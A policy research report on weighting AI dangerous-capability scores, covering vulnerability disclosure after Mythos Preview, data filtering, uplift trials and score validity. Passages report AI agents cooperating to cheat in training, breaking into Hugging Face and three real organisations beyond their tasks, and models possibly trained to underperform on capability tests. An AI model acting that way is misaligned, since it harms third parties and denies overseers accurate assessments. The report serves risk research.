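Companies have not settled how to count a model's benefits to defenders. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), developers must weigh these benefits when they decide whether a model has crossed a cyber threshold. But it lists thresholds from six companies, and only one of them, from Meta, mentions defenders. That threshold covers models that can find and exploit critical flaws "before defenders can find and patch them". Most of the others describe what attackers could do, which is closer to a gross weight. The Forum gives no method for subtracting the benefits and wants experts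 and policymakers to help decide which tradeoffs are acceptable. It also warns that only well-resourced organisations may get advanced defensive AI, in which case the average harm averted would overstate how well a small water company is protected.

### What defenders have done with Mythos Preview

The best evidence on defence comes from Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), by the policy research group IAPS, describes this as a differential access programme, the kind shown in the second row of the table.

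Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity flaws published by 21 organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Linux. The total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026, when Anthropic announced the model, and 262% above it in May. In a later update, Epoch AI (2026) put the June total at about 1,550 and the July total at about 2,500, against a monthly record of about 490 before the announcement. These counts use publication dates, and Epoch AI's *Cyber Vulnerabilities* (2026) cautions that reporting practices vary widely. Linux, for example, began reporting thousands of extra bug fixes in 2024. Such changes are unlikely to explain a fivefold rise within months.

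Higher spending is a more serious rival explanation. Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for Anthropic's models, and Epoch AI notes that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. If the number of flaws found rises fourfold while spending doubles, and flaws found are proportional to spending, better skill accounts for only a doubling. The disclosure counts don't include spending, so nobody can do this calculation for the real figures.

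The experience of the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, offers some support for the spending explanation. They had already checked their code with several AI tools, and Mythos Preview found only one further flaw, of low severity, along with four false positives. But curl is one of the most heavily audited programs in the world, so this is weak evidence about ordinary software. Epoch AI concludes that the model's advantage in finding flaws is probably that it produces fewer false alarms and judges severity better. That could still prevent a lot of harm, because people have to check what the model finds.

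Publishing a flaw prevents no harm until somebody fixes it and users install the patch. By May 22, Anthropic had confirmed 1,726 of the model's findings in open-source software as valid, but maintainers had patched only 97 of them, or 5.6%, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026). deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, expects AI to eventually make code harder to exploit than ever, but calls the transition "a critical window of risk". He runs Google's cloud security business, which sells protection against that risk, but the patching figures support his concern about the transition.

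Publication can also help attackers, who can study a patch to learn what it fixes. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports research by Google on flaws from all organisations. Attackers exploited 141 flaws in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, which is about two thirds more per month. Google's researchers think most of the growth comes from flaws that were already public. In one case, an AI research agent found a flaw, and attackers were using it within four days of its disclosure.

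Disclosure may still have done more good than harm. Attackers exploited only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026, by Google's count. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck puts the share at about 1.4% and says it has been stable. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) reports that VulnCheck also found AI-discovered flaws no more or less likely to be exploited than other flaws in the first half of the year. But a stable share of many more disclosures means more exploited flaws, and attackers are getting faster. The median time from publication to first exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026.

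Patching can also cause harm. CNA's *Patching in the AI age may underlie some of the major tech* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. Experts suspect that hurried patches contributed to recent disruptions in banking and travel, although the causes remain unclear. If patching averted 8 units of harm but caused 1 unit through outages, the net weight in the example would be 3 rather than 2.

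None of these figures measures harm averted. To estimate it, analysts would need to know how many of the patched flaws attackers would otherwise have found and used. That number could be small, since attackers use so few flaws, or large, if attackers will soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview.

### Removing the dangerous part

Developers would not have to choose between gross and net weights if they could remove the harmful part of a skill and keep the rest. This looks difficult for hacking. According to Irregular's *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis*, the company leaves coding out of its list of cyber skills because there is no good way to draw a clear boundary between coding ability and hacking ability, even though the two probably go together.

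Biology looks more promising, because developers can leave some of the relevant material out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered text about dual-use biology out of the training data for language models with 6.9 billion parameters, using less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The filtered models resisted relearning the material through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. This was more than ten times as much as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information that a user supplied in the prompt.

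Resisting 10,000 fine-tuning steps is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because the steps are cheap. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill et al., 2026) estimates that reversing the filter would cost less than $100 if the attacker had suitable text and knew how to fine-tune a model.

Maiwald and colleagues trained models to learn patterns in protein sequences, with and without viral proteins in the training data. The models came in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. One test was to predict how mutations change what a protein does. Removing viral proteins lowered the largest model's average rank correlation with laboratory results by 0.124 on 31 sets of viral measurements and left it almost unchanged on 186 non-viral sets.

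The filter had more effect on larger models. From the smallest model size to the largest, the correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for unfiltered models but only 0.071 for filtered ones, though the filtered models gained as much as the unfiltered ones on other proteins. But most of the loss was in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. On the family that includes influenza, the correlation fell by only 0.018, so a tester who cared mainly about pandemic influenza would have learned little from the average.

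The removal could also be undone by fine-tuning on the missing proteins, which are mostly public. This restored the lost performance for under $80 of computing time, even for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so it could become an obstacle for much larger models. Fine-tuning only on laboratory results for non-viral proteins also restored some of the skill, closing 63% of the filtered model's original gap in predicting viral mutations, but only 33% of the gap on a separate set of 16 tests.

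These experiments found little damage to neighbouring skills, but they did not measure the effect on people who need the removed skill. A vaccine researcher who wants to predict mutations in a virus loses as much as someone trying to make the virus more dangerous. In the example, the filter would remove both the 10 units of harm enabled and the 8 averted. An attacker could then spend $80 to restore the model and enable the 10 units of harm again, while researchers could avert the 8 only if they also knew how to restore it.

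*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) aims to keep the benefit by giving different users different skills. The method adds small modules to a language model and, during training, directs most of what the model learns from texts on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics into a separate module for each subject. The developer can then switch the virology module off for most users but leave it on for a vaccine laboratory. With a module off, the model performed much like one trained on filtered data, and the method needed one training run instead of five. The model also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge far better than models treated with unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge after training.

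The fine-tuning in that test used only about half a million tokens per subject, a six-hundredth of the amount used in *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues expect that a better-equipped attacker could recover some of the knowledge. Their cybersecurity module also learned from research papers, so switching it off would probably have less effect on a model that can work out an attack by reading code.

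*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a related method that also confines knowledge to chosen parameters during training. When researchers used it to remove biology learned from Wikipedia, it balanced forgetting biology and retaining other knowledge better than filtering did, and it worked well even with mislabelled training data. However, it made training somewhat less efficient.

Modules like these change the weight for release much more than the weight for security. If the developer can reliably keep the virology module from attackers, releasing the rest of the model enables little of the harm, and trusted laboratories still get the benefit. But the developer's servers hold every module, so a thief who stole the complete model would get the full skill. Filtering protects better against theft, at least until the thief fine-tunes the model.

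### Optimism and excessive caution

The main worry about net weights is that developers will overestimate the harm a skill averts. They earn money by releasing models, and a generous estimate makes a release easier to justify. Averting harm also depends on other people, such as maintainers who have to write patches and hospitals that have to install them, whereas a single capable attacker can cause much of the harm the skill enables.

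Subtraction makes the errors worse. If each figure in the example could be wrong by 20% in either direction, the gross weight would be between 8 and 12, but the net weight could be anywhere from −1.6 to 5.6, so the tester could not tell whether the skill makes the world safer.

One objection to gross weights is that using them to decide what to release would rule out most useful science. Gross weights count only the harm a skill enables, so a skill that enables 10 units of harm and averts 100 gets the same weight as one that enables 10 and averts none. Roland and colleagues point out that the knowledge needed to make vaccines overlaps with that needed to make biological weapons. Chemistry, programming and even fluent writing also help some attackers, so a developer who withheld every skill with a positive gross weight would have very little left to release.

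This is a good argument against using gross weights as a rule for release, but not against using them for security, where a high weight only means that a developer should guard the model well. For release decisions, a reasonable compromise is to subtract averted harm only as evidence of it arrives, preferably from people who do not profit from the release. If a tester credited the 8 units in proportion to the share of confirmed flaws that maintainers had patched, the 5.6% patched by late May would reduce the weight only from 10 to about 9.6. At 90%, the weight would fall to 2.8. This share is a crude measure because a few flaws account for most attacks, so before giving the credit, testers should check whether maintainers have patched the flaws that attackers are most likely to use.

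## Do scores on high-risk tasks predict harm outside the test?

Every risk weight is in effect a prediction about harm. Testers could check it by measuring the weighted score's predictive validity, which is how well the score forecasts outcomes not used to build it. A university, for example, can compare applicants' entrance exam marks with their later degrees. But testers who weight tasks by catastrophic risk have almost no outcomes to compare with their scores, and the CDC has the same problem with its influenza scores.

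Suppose, using invented figures, that models scoring above some cutoff have a 2% chance a year of contributing to a catastrophe, and models below it have a 0.2% chance. The score would be very good, because it separates models whose danger differs tenfold. But testers would need to observe high-scoring models in use for about 114 model-years, such as 38 models for three years each, to have a 90% chance of seeing at least one catastrophe.

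When people act on a score, they also make it harder to tell whether the score predicts harm. If high-scoring models would have caused serious incidents 10% of the time, and developers add safeguards that cut this to 1%, those models will have a lower incident rate than low-scoring models that cause incidents 2% of the time. High scores would then appear to predict less harm, even though developers had used them to find the riskier models and make them safer.

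Researchers therefore check each link between scores and harm separately. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds AI safety research, asks for construct validity, meaning that models with high scores do well at the real task and models with low scores do badly. Nobody can test this directly for weapons or serious cyberattacks, so testers use safe proxy tasks. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a proxy should first predict performance on similar safe tasks, for example by explaining more than 25% of the variation in new data. This threshold is low, since almost three quarters of the variation could still come from things the proxy does not measure.

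### Written tests and laboratory work

The best evidence on any of these links comes from biology. The non-profit SecureBio made the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts averaged 22% on the parts they took, while the latest models score 55% to 61%. A tester who relied on these scores would give virology a high weight.

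Models also help people answer written questions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to several models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Those with models beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. However, the study had only 57 participants, and just ten of them did the multiple-choice and short-answer sets.

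Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested in a real laboratory whether language models help novices. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They were randomly assigned to two groups: 77 could use the leading models with the safety filters switched off, and 76 had only the internet. The main outcome was finishing all three core tasks, which 4 people with models (5.2%) and 5 without (6.6%) did.

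The models seemed to help with parts of the work. For example, 68.8% of people with models succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of those without, although this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have had no effect or more than doubled the chance.

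If the baseline chance of success were the same in both studies, a weight based on the written tasks would be about 7.5 times as large as one based on the laboratory work. The 4.16-fold uplift on the written tasks would add 3.16 times the baseline harm, while the 1.42-fold uplift in the laboratory would add 0.42 times.

### Why the results differ

The laboratory trial was too small for the success rates it found. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

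Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers decide beforehand what size of effect would worry them and then test whether the data rule it out. The upper end of the pooled estimate's interval is 2.62, so the estimate is evidence against a fivefold uplift, the example they use, but not against a twofold uplift.

One likely reason the best estimate was so much lower in the laboratory is that the work there required hands-on skill. Participants in both groups of the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which makes sense if they needed to watch somebody do the work. The people with models also became less convinced over the eight weeks that the models were helping. Low statistical power does not explain the lower estimate, and neither does the age of the models, since both studies used models of about the same generation.

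Researchers disagree about how large this barrier is. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that people confuse basic techniques, which take days or weeks to learn, with expert judgement, which takes years. They think the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic techniques. The trial partly supports them, because more than half of the internet group grew cells, which the organisers had expected to be hard. But very few people in either group completed the whole sequence.

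Bad advice was another reason. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks. In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set before doing any laboratory work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having chosen correctly, of whom 12 (21%) went on to succeed. According to the notebooks, only 29 had used the right pieces and the right method, so the success rate at the hands-on stage could have been as high as 41%.

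Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better, so a new trial could find more uplift. This is plausible, but the replayed conversations test only the models' written advice, and the 29 people who avoided the mistakes may have been more able than the rest.

Novices may also have been poor at getting help from the models. In the trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded a photograph of their work, though people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat novices using them. METR (2026) points out that a trial measures a model's ability and its users' skill together, so it could underestimate the danger if people get better at using models or somebody builds tools that are easier to use.

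By contrast, Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that, in AISI's internal studies, novices with access to a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. But without a comparison group, such successes don't show uplift, since novices with only the internet also succeeded at some of the tasks in the trial.

All of these results are hard to apply to new models because trials are slow compared with model releases. Four leading models came out while the trial was running. METR proposes running trials about twice a year to check whether testers are still interpreting the quicker written tests correctly. METR thinks too few people can run such trials well. Cost is not the main obstacle, since the trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million METR gives for one widely used biology benchmark.

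### Hacking outside the test

A newer trial found a similar gap in cybersecurity. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, assigned 157 people to hacking challenges with or without AI between September 2025 and January 2026. The uplift on complete attacks was mostly not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder ones. On the easiest, AI raised novices' completion rate by 18 percentage points and technical participants' by 5. The safeguards were on, unlike in the laboratory trial, and half of the people with AI had requests refused.

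These results are weak evidence about the models of late 2026, which can run attacks by themselves. If a model completes a whole attack without help, its user's skill hardly matters, and uplift for a novice approaches the model's success rate. For such models, the most relevant evidence comes from real incidents.

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to do much of the work in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. A small number of the intrusions succeeded. The case shows that attackers found Claude's hacking skills useful, but not how many of the intrusions the group would have managed without AI. The group was also very different from the novices in the trials. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington policy research centre CSIS, compares an attacker's resources to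 a partly built ladder, with AI adding some of the missing rungs. A state-backed group may need AI to fill only one or two gaps.

OpenAI's agents apparently broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 to cheat on an internal cyber test. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. People had set the tasks, but nobody had asked the models to attack any of these organisations.

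AISI's simulated company networks have no active defenders, so it was reasonable to expect models to do worse against real companies. The incidents show that models that did well in simulations could also get into real organisations, so the scores were not meaningless despite the missing defenders. The incidents do not show how often such attempts succeed, because failed attempts rarely make the news and nobody has published comparable success rates for real targets.

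Real success rates could be much lower than simulated ones without invalidating the weights. Suppose one model completes 60% of simulated attacks and another 20%, and real defenders cut both rates to a thirtieth, or 2% and 0.67%. The scores would greatly overstate each model's danger, but the ratio between them would still be right. If defenders stopped the weaker model completely and the stronger one only half the time, the simulated ratio would be too low. A developer who uses a fixed cutoff needs the actual rates, whereas one deciding which of two models to guard more closely may need only the ratio.

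The Hugging Face break-in also followed a warning sign that no capability score would have recorded. According to a timeline that CSIS cites, OpenAI had found its models cooperating to cheat during training weeks before the break-in. It fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training, but the models were cooperating again within days.

### Rising scores and flat harm

A model can get much better at a dangerous task without causing more harm if hardly anyone attempts such harm or other barriers remain. Few people want to release a pathogen, and those who do still need materials and a laboratory. CSIS makes the same point about propaganda, which needs an audience.

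The Forecasting Research Institute asked biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters how much laboratory skill matters for the risk of a human-caused outbreak that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast for 2028 was 0.3%. It rose to 0.7% if a repeat of the laboratory trial found that 25% of people with AI models completed the core tasks, against 5% without. A fivefold rise in novices' success therefore raised the forecast risk only about 2.3 times. This would be expected if roughly a third of the risk came from novices and the rest, such as the risk from laboratory accidents, stayed the same. A weight that assumed harm rises in proportion to novices' success would be too high.

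Better defences can also hide the effect of a skill. If models become twice as good at breaking into networks while companies become twice as hard to break into, the number of successful attacks stays the same. Without the better models, it would have halved. The weight on hacking could therefore still be correct, because it measures what better hacking adds when everything else stays fixed.

But a tester can use this argument to excuse any failed prediction. To prevent that, the tester should say in advance which quantities they expect to change and by how much. For hacking, these could be the number of attempts that security companies record, the share that succeed and the time defenders take to respond. If the score doubled and none of these changed as predicted, the weight would probably be too high.

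### Scores that are too low

A test score can also understate what a model can do. A model tested with its safeguards on gets a low score whether it can't do the tasks or refuses to do them. A model that can complete 80% of hacking tasks but refuses three quarters of those scores 20%, the same as a model that can complete only 20% and refuses nothing.

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that developers should publish test results both with and without safeguards. Results without safeguards are evidence of what a determined attacker or someone who stole the model could do, and results with them are evidence of how well the safeguards work. In early 2025, they found that OpenAI had reported both for one model, Google had reported only results with safeguards, and Anthropic had reported only results from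 versions that rarely refused. Meta had said only that it found no meaningful uplift. Outside evaluators mostly tested models with safeguards on, possibly because developers gave them no other access.

Capability elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best performance, is hard to check from outside. Suppose a developer must add safeguards to any model that scores 50% or more, and three reasonable test setups give 42%, 48% and 57%. A developer that wants to avoid the safeguards has a reason to stop after the second setup, and it could do so without falsifying any result. A rule that counts the highest score and sets a minimum amount of testing effort in advance would remove much of this incentive.

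Developers could also manipulate scores deliberately. Open Philanthropy lists as an open question how easily a developer could train a model to do worse on a particular dangerous-capability test in a way that is hard to detect. A developer could get much the same result more crudely by training the model to refuse the test's questions and reporting the refusals as a lack of ability. Independent testers with access to a version without safeguards could catch the refusals, but might not detect that a model was trained to do worse.

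These errors affect the weights as well as the scores. If a model scores 20% on a hacking test that understates its skill, and attackers then use the model successfully, an analyst may wrongly conclude that modest hacking skill is very dangerous and raise the test's weight.

### Checks that testers can run now

Testers can at least check whether their uncertainty about the weights matters. In this invented example, a developer scores two models on biology and hacking and adds safeguards to any model with a combined score of 0.4 or more. The developer tries two sets of weights, one that weights biology and hacking equally and one that divides biology's weight relative to hacking by 7.5, the gap between the written and laboratory results.

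| | Biology score | Hacking score | Equal weights | Biology cut by 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model J | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Model K | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.56 |

Model K needs safeguards under either set of weights, so the developer can add them without settling how much biology should count. Model J needs them only if biology counts at least a third as much as hacking. The developer should publish that threshold so readers can see which disagreement the decision depends on and where more evidence would be worth collecting. Another laboratory trial could change the decision about model J, while another hacking test would be less likely to.

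Published predictions are a stronger check because they can turn out wrong. Before the laboratory trial's results were known, Parry and colleagues asked 77 people to predict how many participants would finish the core tasks. These are the median predictions:

| | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
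| **Actual result** | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists did worst, although they knew the most about the work. This is weak evidence about who should set the weights, because it comes from only 17 virologists and a single trial, but it supports weighting experts by their record on test questions, as Cooke's method does. After seeing the result, the forecasters who answered a second survey lowered their median estimate of the outbreak risk from 0.3% to 0.2%.

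The same forecasters expect 7% of the model group to finish if the trial is repeated with 2026 models, whereas Rodriguez and colleagues think newer models could help much more. A repeat would help settle this, and testers could also use it to compare weighting schemes by publishing each scheme's predictions beforehand and scoring them afterwards. A common score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If one scheme gives 90%, 70% and 20% to three events and only the first happens, its average error is 0.18. A more cautious scheme that gives 60%, 40% and 30% does better, with an average error of about 0.14. The comparison should also include predictions from a plain general score, to check whether the risk weights improve on it.

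Trials could eventually supply the weights. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest fitting an equation that predicts uplift from a model's benchmark scores. The coefficient on each benchmark would show how much a better score raises uplift, and developers could then estimate the uplift from a new model without waiting months for a trial. But with three trials and ten benchmarks, infinitely many sets of coefficients would fit the results, so the method needs many more trials than anyone has run.

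For ordinary cybercrime, analysts can compare modelled damage with reported damage. SaferAI's risk models already break down expected losses by type of attack. Victims don't report every loss, so the totals may not match even if a model is right. Comparing growth rates is fairer, as long as the share of losses reported stays about the same. If a model predicted that AI would raise phishing losses by 40% and ransomware losses by 10%, and reports showed rises of 15% and 12%, the weight on phishing skills would look too high.

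Losses also change for reasons unrelated to AI, so Aguirre and colleagues want security teams and AI developers to build a shared database linking misuse of models to malicious activity. Analysts could then check whether attacks that used a particular skill became more common or more damaging after models improved at it.
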